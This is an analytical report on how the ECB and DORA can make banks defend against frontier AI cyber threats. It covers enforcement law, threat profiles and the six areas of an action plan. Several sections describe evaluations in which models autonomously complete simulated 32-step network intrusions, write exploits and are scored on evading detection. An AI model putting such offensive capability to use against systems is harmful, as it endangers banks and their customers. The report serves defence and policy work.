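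The 12-month ground looks well suited to a threat that has not fully arrived, but the ECB would still need evidence about the particular bank. A forecast that attackers will soon have a Mythos-class model is not enough by itself, though it might be enough alongside records showing that the bank already misses half of its own patching deadlines.

Under Article 18, the ECB can fine a bank that "intentionally or negligently" breaches directly applicable EU law. The maximum is twice the profit the bank gained or the loss it avoided, where the ECB can calculate that, or 10% of annual turnover. If the bank is a subsidiary, the calculation uses the turnover of the whole group. Any fine must be proportionate to the breach.

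Article 18 applies only where EU law provides for fines for the breach. A DORA breach probably qualifies, because Article 50 of DORA requires EU countries to let supervisors impose measures "of pecuniary nature", although DORA sets no fine amounts for banks. The ECB cannot use Article 18 to fine individual managers and must ask national authorities to open proceedings against them.

A separate regulation, 2532/98, covers banks that disobey an ECB decision. It has the same 10% ceiling for fines and also allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the bank fails to comply, for up to six months.

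### From an unmet expectation to an enforceable order

Suppose the ECB thinks a bank patches too slowly and the bank disagrees. To make its view binding, the ECB has to go through several steps:

1. The Joint Supervisory Team discusses the action plan with the bank and points out the weakness.
2. If the bank does not fix it, the team collects evidence through information requests or an inspection.
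3. The ECB identifies a ground under Article 16, such as a breach of the patching rules in the technical standards.
4. The ECB tells the bank its objections and lets it respond. The bank can see the file, apart from confidential information, and the ECB may rely only on objections that the bank was able to comment on.
5. The ECB's Supervisory Board submits a draft decision with reasons. It takes effect unless the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, objects within ten working days at most.
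6. The bank can ask for an internal review within a month, bring a case in the EU courts, or do both. It normally has to obey the decision in the meantime.
7. If the bank still does not comply, the ECB can impose penalties.

In an emergency, the ECB can issue a provisional decision first and hear the bank afterwards, but only to prevent significant damage to the financial system.

The ECB has followed a similar path with climate risk. It published its expectations in a guide in 2020 and later set deadlines for individual banks in binding decisions. In November 2025, it imposed penalty payments of €187,650 on the Spanish bank Abanca for missing one of those deadlines. The penalty was for breaching the binding decision, which covered something the ECB had first set out as an expectation.

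The process had barely begun for frontier AI models by late 2026. As of 9 November, the ECB was assessing the action plans to identify areas for improvement and share good practices. It mentioned escalating its measures only for credit and related financial risks.

A bank that does not scan its payment system every week has broken a clear rule, so the ECB would have little difficulty with the third step. No rule requires a bank to buy the AI-based tools that Buch mentioned. If a bank scans weekly but declines to buy them, the ECB would have to show that the bank does not manage its risks soundly without them, a judgement on which supervisors have wide discretion.

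### Do expectations become rules without the safeguards?

That discretion underlies a common complaint about supervisory guides. A legislature debates a law in public before passing it, and a bank has a right to be heard before the ECB issues a decision against it. The ECB can publish an expectation without either step. If supervisors then judge banks by it, banks will follow it as if it were law, and nobody will have tested whether the ECB had the power to impose it.

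Banks had told the ECB that guides, although not binding, "are in practice sometimes perceived as shaping supervisory outcomes as if they were", and asked what would happen if they departed from one. Elderson acknowledged the complaint in May. He replied that expectations are only a starting point for discussion, and that a bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices in a guide.

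Elderson attached a condition to his reply, and repeated it in a note to his June speech. The bank must have put in place other practices that are "more appropriate" to its risk profile, business model and circumstances. Taken literally, this means the bank must show that its practices suit it better than the ECB's suggestion, not just equally well. The law contains no such test. DORA requires the bank's measures to be appropriate, and several different measures can be. Elderson may not have intended the stricter reading, but a cautious compliance officer will notice it.

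A&O Shearman's client briefing, *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), also treats the non-binding letter as a set of requirements and calls compliance "an immediate priority". It recommends that banks outside the letter's scope assess themselves against it too. Law firms earn money from such assessments, so the briefing is better evidence of how a bank's board sees the letter after lawyers have summarised it than of what the bank has to do.

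A bank has practical reasons to meet its supervisor's expectations. The team that reads its action plan also helps to assess its risks each year, and that assessment feeds into its capital requirement. Few banks would want to argue with that team about a security tool that costs a fraction of the extra capital they might have to hold. Elderson said that the ECB was training its staff to treat expectations as a starting point, which suggests that some had been treating them as more than that.

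EU courts have developed some protection. The leading case is *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19), which the Court of Justice decided in July 2021. The French banking federation (FBF) challenged an announcement by France's banking supervisor (ACPR) that it would follow European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products. The Court held that the guidelines were not binding, so the federation could not have asked the EU courts directly to annul them. But a French court hearing the federation's challenge could ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court then reviewed them and concluded that the Authority had stayed within the powers that EU legislation gave it.

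This is of limited help to significant institutions. The French federation could challenge the ACPR's announcement in a national court, but the ECB supervises significant institutions itself, so there may be no national measure to challenge. These banks usually have to wait for an ECB decision and contest that.

A direct challenge is possible if a text is binding in substance, whatever its author calls it. The United Kingdom won such a case in 2015 against an ECB policy paper that required clearing houses handling large volumes of euro trades to be located in the euro area. The EU's General Court found that the paper had binding effects and annulled the requirement because the ECB had no power to impose it. Buch's letter would probably not meet that test because it offers its measures "for consideration", though a letter ordering every bank to install a named AI scanner by March might.

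When the ECB issues a decision, it must justify the measure for the individual bank and not rely only on its general view of a risk. In 2020 the General Court annulled parts of ECB decisions against several French banks about how certain payment commitments affected their capital. The ECB had relied on the third ground in Article 16, unsound management of risks, without examining each bank's situation closely enough. To order a bank to strengthen its cyber defences, the ECB would likewise have to examine that bank's systems and explain why it needs the measure.

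Elderson is therefore right about the law, but the complaint is valid on the timing of the safeguards. A bank gets a hearing, written reasons and judicial review only if it resists long enough to receive a decision, and most of the pressure comes before that. The ECB could reduce the problem with little effort by naming the DORA article behind each expectation. Banks could then see which items repeat the law, which interpret it and which are only suggestions.

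### Impossibility and legal certainty

The Court of Justice counts a legal counterpart of "ought implies can" among the general principles of EU law. But the courts apply it strictly, as a 2018 case about Italian property tax shows.

Italy had exempted certain non-profit bodies, including religious ones, from the tax. The European Commission decided the exemption was unlawful state aid but did not order Italy to recover the money, because Italian tax records did not show which owners had benefited. A private school, the Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori, challenged that decision and won on the question of recovery. The Court held that gaps in the records did not prove recovery was impossible, and that the Commission should have checked for other ways to recover all or part of the money.

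If a bank pleaded impossibility because it lacks Mythos, a court would probably apply the same reasoning and ask whether the bank could have protected its systems by other means, even partly.

The principle does help a bank that depends on someone else's decision. In a 2016 case, a Hungarian garage had lost the right to call itself an authorised Mercedes repairer, and it asked several websites to take down its old advertisements. Some left them up. The Court of Justice held that the garage was not responsible for advertisements it could not control. By the same logic, if Anthropic rejects a bank's application, the ECB could hardly penalise the bank for it.

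Banks might also invoke force majeure, which excuses a failure caused by abnormal and unforeseeable events outside a party's control. The argument is weak because the ECB has warned every significant institution in writing. A bank could still say it did not foresee a particular flaw, but it could no longer say that about the general kind of attack.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 explicitly addresses inability in one area, encryption. A bank that cannot follow leading practices, use the most reliable techniques or update its encryption must still reduce and monitor the risk through other measures, record them and explain why. These provisions do not cover vulnerability scanning, but they show how the Commission handled the same problem for encryption, and a supervisor could reasonably ask banks without Mythos to keep similar records.

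Impossibility also matters for fines. The ECB can fine a bank only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a bank that did everything it could was not negligent.

Another limit is legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell from the law what it requires of them, particularly where they could face a penalty. The weekly scanning rule easily meets this standard. DORA's requirement for "appropriate" tools and policies is vaguer, though a bank can usually recognise a gross failure, such as leaving a known critical flaw in its online banking for months. A fine for missing a three-day patching deadline would be hard to defend if the deadline appeared only in a speech, but much easier if the bank had set the deadline itself, as the technical standards require, or if the ECB had imposed it in a decision. However, a bank that sets itself ambitious deadlines gives its supervisor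 more to enforce than one that sets lax ones, so supervisors have to examine whether the deadlines are sensible as well as whether the bank meets them.

### How far the duties shrink for a small bank

Buch wrote only to significant institutions, but DORA also applies to the smaller banks that national authorities supervise. A&O Shearman expected those authorities, including Germany's BaFin, to make similar demands soon. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) are meant to help national supervisors set their own priorities for smaller banks "in a proportionate manner".

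DORA has no general exemption for ordinary small banks. Its simplified regime, in Article 16, covers only certain small investment firms, payment and e-money firms, pension institutions and a few specially exempted lenders. Many of its other exceptions are for microenterprises, but hardly any bank is small enough to qualify, because a microenterprise must have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

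The law therefore relies mainly on the proportionality principle in Article 4 to fit its demands to each bank. A local savings bank with one office and a standard software package can have a shorter risk policy, fewer scenarios and a smaller security team than an international bank. Its supervisor may never select it for a threat-led penetration test, because selection depends on the bank's importance to the financial system, its risk profile and the maturity of its technology. But if it runs its own payment system, it must scan that system every week, just as a large bank must, and test it every year.

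Those tasks have fixed costs, which, as the ESRB noted, weigh more on small banks. If, hypothetically, a scanner and the specialist who reads its results cost €200,000 a year, they would take up 4% of annual profit at a bank that makes €5 million and 0.004% at one that makes €5 billion. Frontier AI models probably add to these costs, since more frequent patches require more testing at banks of any size.

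Elderson said on 3 June that this was "no reason for inaction", and DORA supports him on that narrow point. The board sets the security budget and has a legal duty to make it appropriate, so it cannot cite its own small budget as a reason to do nothing. But he gave no figures for what small banks would have to spend. He set "a sufficient level" of resilience as the standard for all banks, and a bank with six IT staff cannot work out from that how many of them should work on patches. Proportionality limits what a supervisor can demand from that bank, even when more security would plainly be better.

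In a note to the speech, he suggested easing other burdens by raising the €5 billion threshold below which a bank can qualify for simpler banking rules, and by extending those rules, though he insisted that prudent risk management must not suffer. In May he had said that the ECB was developing lighter supervision and reporting for such banks, including less intensive assessments and stress tests. Fewer reports would free some staff time for security but would not change DORA, which has no €5 billion threshold.

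Sharing the work would probably help small banks more. DORA lets a bank outsource checks of its own compliance, although the bank remains fully responsible for the result. Banks that use the same technology supplier may be able to join one pooled threat-led penetration test of its services. Many small banks already share a supplier for their main systems, and one good security team there can protect them all for less than each would pay alone, but a flaw the team misses exposes all of those banks at once.

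## Describing a threat without access to the model

DORA requires a bank to identify the cyber threats relevant to its systems, and the ECB has to judge whether it has. In the spring of 2026, neither could try Mythos. A supervisor can still describe what an attacker can do, how quickly and at what cost, without specifying which model the attacker uses.

### Capabilities instead of product names

According to A&O Shearman's summary, Buch's letter of 7 July treated the new models as a long-term structural shift in the threat, not as a risk tied to any single tool. The ESRB defined frontier AI models as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyberattack or defence, and cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber only as examples.

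Nuclear regulators have long worked in a similar way. They give the operator of a plant a "design basis threat", a profile of the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills, and the operator has to show that the plant's security could stop them. A profile for banks might look like this (the middle column is illustrative and is not the ECB's wording):

| Capability | Possible specification | What it affects at a bank |
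|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | A working exploit within a day of a patch's release | How long a system can safely stay unpatched |
| Chaining | Several minor flaws combined into full control of a machine | Which flaws can wait |
| Autonomy after entry | Dozens of further steps without human help | How far an intruder gets before staff notice |
| Cost | Less than €100 per attempt | Which criminals are a realistic threat |
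| Scale | Attacks on many banks at once | Whether shared suppliers and response teams can cope |

A product name would tell a bank less than a description of the threat, and it would go out of date sooner. Anthropic had released three successors to Mythos Preview by November. A bank could also argue that an expectation about Mythos did not cover an attacker who used an OpenAI model.

The method works only if the numbers are roughly right. If the ECB assumes that exploits take a day when they take a month, banks will rush changes into their payment systems and cause outages for no benefit. The ECB therefore needs evidence for each line of the profile from people who have run the models.

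### What the simulated attacks measured

The most detailed independent tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to work through 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

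Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The ESRB cited the same test to show how fast the models had improved. It wrote that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, about 11 steps, while the latest ones could complete all of it. This compares an average with a best result. Even so, the average doubled within months, from about 11 steps to 22.

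Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model similar to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But barely three weeks after Mythos Preview launched, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Like Mythos Preview, it averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

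AISI updated its results on 13 May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 had now completed three of ten runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview had completed six, as well as three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be luck, but its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement is real, two versions sold under the same name differed in ability, which is another reason to keep product names out of an expectation.

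AISI also runs a set of shorter tasks that require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It uses the results to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

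Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep scores comparable with older models. Human completion times for most tasks were also expert estimates rather than measurements. A supervisor can conclude that model abilities grow substantially within one annual planning cycle, so any specification needs a date and a scheduled review.

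### From a test network to a bank

AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than a real company's. They had no defenders or monitoring tools, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started inside the network, so the test did not measure how hard it is to break in. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

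Later in the year the security company Irregular tested a newer model, from OpenAI, against better defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not break into any that were fully hardened. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was therefore better at exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly better at hiding, which favours a bank that watches its network closely. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result may not last.

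Most euro area banks fall between AISI's undefended network and Irregular's hardened targets. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. A bank with deficiencies still has security staff and alarms, but it probably also has a neglected server, and an attacker needs only one. The ECB can reasonably tell banks to assume that an AI attacker will get through dozens of steps in any unmonitored part of the network. The tests give it much less basis for saying how far the attacker would get in a monitored part.

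### Developers' figures and what banks found

The time an attacker needs to write an exploit matters most for patching, but estimates of it have the least independent support. The ESRB wrote that current models "reportedly" shorten the whole process to much less than a day. AISI's tests compare models with human experts and do not measure the time between a patch and an exploit.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own test of Mythos Preview, which CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, relayed in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. The model tried to exploit vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. It produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. Anthropic chose the target and the rules, and a browser exploit is only one stage of an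 attack on a bank, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to favourable test conditions.

Developers' counts of vulnerabilities are less useful to a supervisor. Anthropic has reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call*, the consultant Guillaume Campagne (2026) cautioned that this figure is the vendor's own. Outsiders cannot check most of it because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. The total also depends on how much software Anthropic's partners scanned, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws remain in any one bank.

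In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The Firefox result fits the jump in exploitation, and the single new vulnerability that Project Glasswing found in curl fits the unclear gain in discovery. On this evidence, a supervisor can be more confident that attackers will exploit known flaws quickly than that they will find many unknown ones. Without Mythos, models on the earlier trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026, so a bank that planned for that trend would have gained little time.

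The banks with access have disclosed very little beyond the "scores" of weaknesses that Burger and Becker mentioned. These banks, which have some of the biggest security budgets in the world, rushed to fix the weaknesses, which suggests that they took the findings seriously. But "scores" could mean 40 trivial configuration errors or 90 routes into a payment system. A supervisor would want to know how many of the flaws the bank had already recorded, how many an ordinary scanner would have caught, and how many the model could exploit from outside. A bank could share those three totals with a foreign supervisor without revealing any particular flaw.

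The cost of an attack is easier to specify because a rough figure is enough. The German think tank cep put it at about €75, converting a £65 estimate from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If each attempt cost that much and three in ten succeeded, as in AISI's first test, a successful attack would cost about €250. Real attackers also have to get into the network and move the stolen money, but a small criminal gang could afford an attack even if the estimate is ten times too low. The ESRB also concluded that banks must now treat a much larger pool of attackers as a qualified threat.

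### The ECB's own study

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn, 2026) examines how AI is changing cyberattacks, banks' defences and the risk of wider financial disruption. It uses attack records and test results that others had collected. The ECB published it on 16 November as a special feature in its *Financial Stability Review*.

EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) describes an analysis that used cyberattack records retrieved on 10 November and AI cybersecurity test scores extracted on 11 November. The analysis also compared what the models cost and how users access them.

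Their most important finding for banks was that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release. Only the most advanced models could do the harder tests. US developers generally led, Chinese ones caught up within months and European ones progressed more slowly. Chinese models generally cost much less than US ones, and users can often download and modify them, whereas US models typically run only through the vendor.

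The authors concluded that attackers could have the advantage, at least in the near term. Cheap AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, make attacks easier to launch. Defenders have to pay for the most advanced models and follow rules on using them, and regulation slows their decisions. Even a bank with strong security depends on a small group of outside providers, and an incident at one could spread through interrupted services, financial links and lost confidence. The authors called for banks, AI developers, security companies and regulators to coordinate their protection.

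AISI also independently found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed models of four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The lag in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would also reproduce the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The ECB's finding suggests that they did on simpler tests. A downloaded model has no vendor to refuse dangerous requests or close an account, so Anthropic's restrictions do not stop an attacker who uses one.

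This gives a supervisor grounds for two threat profiles instead of one. A bank should expect ordinary criminals to have the abilities measured by the simpler tests now, and a few well-equipped attackers to have those measured by the harder tests. It should also expect ordinary criminals to gain the more advanced abilities within months.

The data on actual attacks are weaker. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), an independent research consortium whose experts code each incident by more than 60 variables. The database covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or hit critical infrastructure. The ECB paper acknowledges that the database omits many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. These are among the attacks a bank most needs to plan for. EuRepoC also widened its inclusion rules in February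 2023, which may explain part of the later rise. Recent attacks enter the records late.

Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, told journalists two days later that cyberattacks were becoming more frequent, according to Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026). If he was relying on these records, the claim is weaker than it sounds. His other point, that the new models make hackers outside government more capable, does not depend on them. Criminal gangs are also free of the geopolitical considerations that he said may hold states back.

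### Is the threat overstated?

Sceptics' best evidence comes from incident reports. Banks must report major technology incidents under DORA, and in June 2026 the EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets published a report on these incidents. Relatively few were cybersecurity incidents, which, as A&O Shearman put it, suggested "systems were currently working well".

Sceptics can add that the most dramatic test results came from networks without defenders and that many other figures came from companies selling the models. Criminals also have easier methods than writing exploits, such as using stolen passwords. Some experts reserved judgement because they lacked outside evidence. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre, wrote in *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (2026) that Mythos was "probably" a step up, subject to an independent European second opinion.

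A counterargument is that incidents lag behind capability. A report published in June could cover at most two months after the release of Mythos Preview, when only a few dozen approved organisations had it. Going by the ECB study, attackers could not download a comparable model until about August, and it was comparable only for simpler work. They still had to build tools around it. A bank may then take a long time to notice an intruder who wants to stay hidden and copy data. The three agencies did not treat their own low count as reassurance for the future, and urged firms to keep their standards high because of the new AI tools.

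This reply is sound for 2026, but people could use it to excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely unless someone sets a time limit. The ECB could set one by stating in advance what evidence would change its view. For instance, it could wait until a downloadable model first completes AISI's 32-step attack as often as Mythos Preview did, then check banks' reports a year later. If they showed no increase in attacks through recently patched flaws, the ECB would have reason to relax its assumption about how quickly attackers write exploits.

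Official bodies also differ over who benefits from the models. The ESRB foresaw a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term, with defenders likely to gain more in the long run. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, was more cautious. It said costs "may favour attackers" and that the medium-term effect depends on who can use the best tools, on computing power and on economic incentives. The cautious view fits the evidence better, because the jump in ability is well documented but nobody has yet published figures showing that attackers have broken into more banks as a result.

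### When even the weakness is secret

On 5 December 2026 supervisors received a warning with far less detail. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks use cryptography to keep data secret and to prove that a payment order or a software update is genuine. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

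They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, encryption and signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that, after a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

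A supervisor cannot write a capability profile from this, because it does not know what an attack would cost, how long it would take or which systems it would work on, and only a small group can run tests. It does know that the two companies now plan to move to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Because the move is expensive, the decision to bring it forward is better evidence of concern than the wording of a press statement. The supervisor also knows which standards the weaknesses do not affect, and a bank can move towards those without learning what is wrong with the old ones.

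The ECB had already signalled in July that banks must start adopting post-quantum cryptography, and promised a separate communication on it, according to A&O Shearman. EU law offers some support too. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires a bank's encryption policy to provide for changing its methods, where necessary, as code-breaking advances. After the December announcement, a supervisor could reasonably ask a bank to:

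- list where it uses cryptography, with which algorithms, and whether the bank or a supplier controls each use;
- bring forward its plan for moving to the post-quantum standards, and get dates from its suppliers;
- start with data that must stay secret for many years, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later;
- stop buying systems whose cryptography it cannot replace.

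The supervisor cannot ask the bank to remove the weak algorithms, because the bank does not know which they are. For the same reason, it cannot demand an assessment of the bank's exposure to these weaknesses, or blame the bank if one of its systems later turns out to use an affected algorithm. It would also be hard to justify imposing Anthropic and OpenAI's own deadline on every bank. The two companies know what they found and can judge how urgent it is, and they do not have to keep decades-old payment systems and card terminals working during the change.

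Banks should not rely on press reports to describe the threat from a model they cannot access. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that a widely used standard in online finance was unaffected. That report is not a reason to leave RSA-2048 systems out of a bank's plan, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA-2048 and those systems will have to move off it eventually.

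If the companies or a government eventually name the algorithms, the ECB can demand their removal by a fixed date. A bank that has finished its list by then, rather than waiting for the names, will know the same day which of its systems to change.

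## Writing expectations that banks can meet without the model

Buch's letter of 7 July 2026, reference SSM-2026-0301, went to banks with unequal access to Mythos. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the recipients included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley as well as euro area banks, and that JPMorganChase had been using Mythos Preview since April. An expectation that relied on the model might have been easy for some recipients to meet and impossible for others. Buch avoided this by describing defences in six areas without describing the model an attacker might use.

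### The six areas of the action plan

An attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to break into. To shrink it, a bank would list its hardware and software, including suppliers' programs and open-source components, and then reduce what faces the internet. Suppose the bank finds a login page for a savings brand it closed in 2019. Switching the page off removes every flaw in it, including undiscovered ones, so it works against Mythos as well as ordinary criminals. CERT-EU found that flaws in internet-facing software were the highest-impact way into EU institutions for the second year running. Buch gave these internet-facing systems top priority for repairs, but added that attacks can also start inside a bank.

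Each patch a bank installs closes a hole that an attacker's model could otherwise exploit. To manage vulnerabilities and patches, a bank would scan its most important systems first and employ enough people to install more patches more often. It would also need a fast way to approve emergency changes. For example, two named managers might approve a critical fix by phone at night instead of waiting for a weekly meeting. Where a supplier runs the system, the contract should require the same speed.

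Monitoring catches intruders who get past the other defences. A bank would watch its access logs and network traffic more closely, especially around internet-facing applications and critical internal systems. If an accounts clerk's login starts querying hundreds of servers at three in the morning, the bank can cut it off before the intruder gets far. An AI model may move through a network much faster than a person, which leaves less time to react. The ESRB noted that an attacker gains time while staff investigate, but that an immediate automated response may interrupt the bank's own services. A bank can decide in advance which systems its software may disconnect without human approval.

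Governance, funding, training and the supply chain form a single area that limits attackers only indirectly. The board checks whether the bank has enough money, staff and tools for faster repairs. It also decides how much disruption to accept, because a patch that requires interrupting online banking gives no protection until someone with the authority approves the interruption. Buch's further reading on this includes guidance from CMORG, a UK financial-sector group on operational resilience. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), CMORG wants firms' risk policies to explicitly support rapid repairs and address the trade-off with keeping services available. Training helps against attackers who don't need an exploit because they trick staff or customers into giving up a password. Banks would also ask suppliers how they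 will cope with a surge of newly disclosed flaws.

Layered defence and modernisation assume that an attacker will get through the outer defences. Segmentation confines the intruder to one part of the network. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. A "zero trust" network checks every user, device and program at each request, even those already inside. A bank would also write its own software more securely and replace systems that no longer receive patches.

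Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that layers of protection work. *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely. It had only gained extra rights on a machine it could already use. Later versions may do better, but the result suggests that finding a flaw is still much easier than getting past all the protections around it.

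A bank with a limited budget should pay first for defences that block an attack outright, such as a firewall rule that refuses every connection from branch computers to the payment system. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* relays a warning from Anthropic's researchers that defences which only make an attack slow and tedious fail against a machine that never tires. Defences that block the attack still hold. Giving a server an obscure name is one of the weaker defences, because it only makes the server tedious to find.

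The last area covers response, recovery and information sharing. If criminals encrypt a bank's main systems, a backup on a separate network lets the bank resume payments whichever flaw they used, but it does not undo data theft. Buch suggested rehearsing difficult cases, including many fast attacks at once, a widespread break-in through a zero-day and the loss of a cloud provider. She also encouraged banks to share vulnerabilities and repair methods through existing trusted groups. Sharing matters more when an attacker can use one exploit on many banks in a day, because the first bank to notice can warn the others.

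### Which measures need an AI model

A bank's ability to carry out these measures depends on what each one requires:

| What the measure needs | Examples | Does the letter ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | Asset inventory, segmentation, multi-factor authentication, tested backups, replacement of unsupported systems | Yes, this is most of the letter |
| A model helps, and an available one can do part of the work | Searching the bank's own code for flaws, checking cloud settings, sorting alerts | Only as an option |
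| Mythos itself | Showing that Mythos finds no serious flaw, matching the findings of a bank that has it | No |

Banks can do everything the letter requires without Mythos. They should prepare for attacks through zero-days, but they can do this by containing and rehearsing such attacks, without finding the zero-days first. The monitoring heading mentions "AI-enabled defensive capabilities", but the only action under it is ordinary monitoring of logs and traffic. Elsewhere Buch wrote that AI-based defensive tools "can help", which lets banks decide whether to use them.

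Supervisors should not ask for a clean Mythos scan even if every bank gains access. The model's results vary between attempts, as they did in AISI's simulated attack, so one scan that finds nothing proves little. The US government could also cut off access again, as it did in June, which could put a well-run bank in breach of any expectation that depended on the model. The ESRB concluded that EU institutions cannot assume early access to future models.

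A single word, such as "all", can also make an expectation impossible to meet. A bank can search its payment software for serious flaws, but it cannot show that it has found "all vulnerabilities".

A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new AI tools, so access to the tools will become necessary to meet the new defensive baseline. This is persuasive for searching millions of lines of code, which people do slowly, but much less so for segmentation and backups, which protect a bank even if nobody has found the flaw. Even for code, a bank may need only a good model, and several are available without an invitation from Anthropic.

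### How far available models can substitute

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), published the day the model was announced, gave the same advice, recommending that defenders without access use generally available models. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, the company had found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere it looked, including in web applications, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel. Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing exploits, so a bank using it would have to do more work to learn which flaws are dangerous.

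The security company XBOW measured part of the remaining gap. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it also had the source code. The difference is large, but Opus 4.6 was not the only alternative. In May CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5 to dozens of EU organisations, and Axios noted that GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of short hacking exercises.

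The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which nine UK government organisations used AI models to search their own public code for weaknesses. The trial produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a machine used to build a key government digital service just by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

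The teams got the best results by breaking the work into stages. One team ran ordinary scanners first, gave the results to a model as leads, had it check whether several flaws could combine into an attack, and then confirmed the flaws in another stage. The centre concluded that, with a good set-up, many models at or near the frontier perform comparably at scanning code. This is encouraging for a bank without Mythos, but the evidence is limited. The centre did not say which models found which flaws, some of the 407 were already known, and all the code was public, whereas a bank's code is mostly confidential.

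CERT-EU built its own testing system from publicly available models and reported that the system consistently found real, exploitable flaws. AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to check a test copy of its research platform, and found a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

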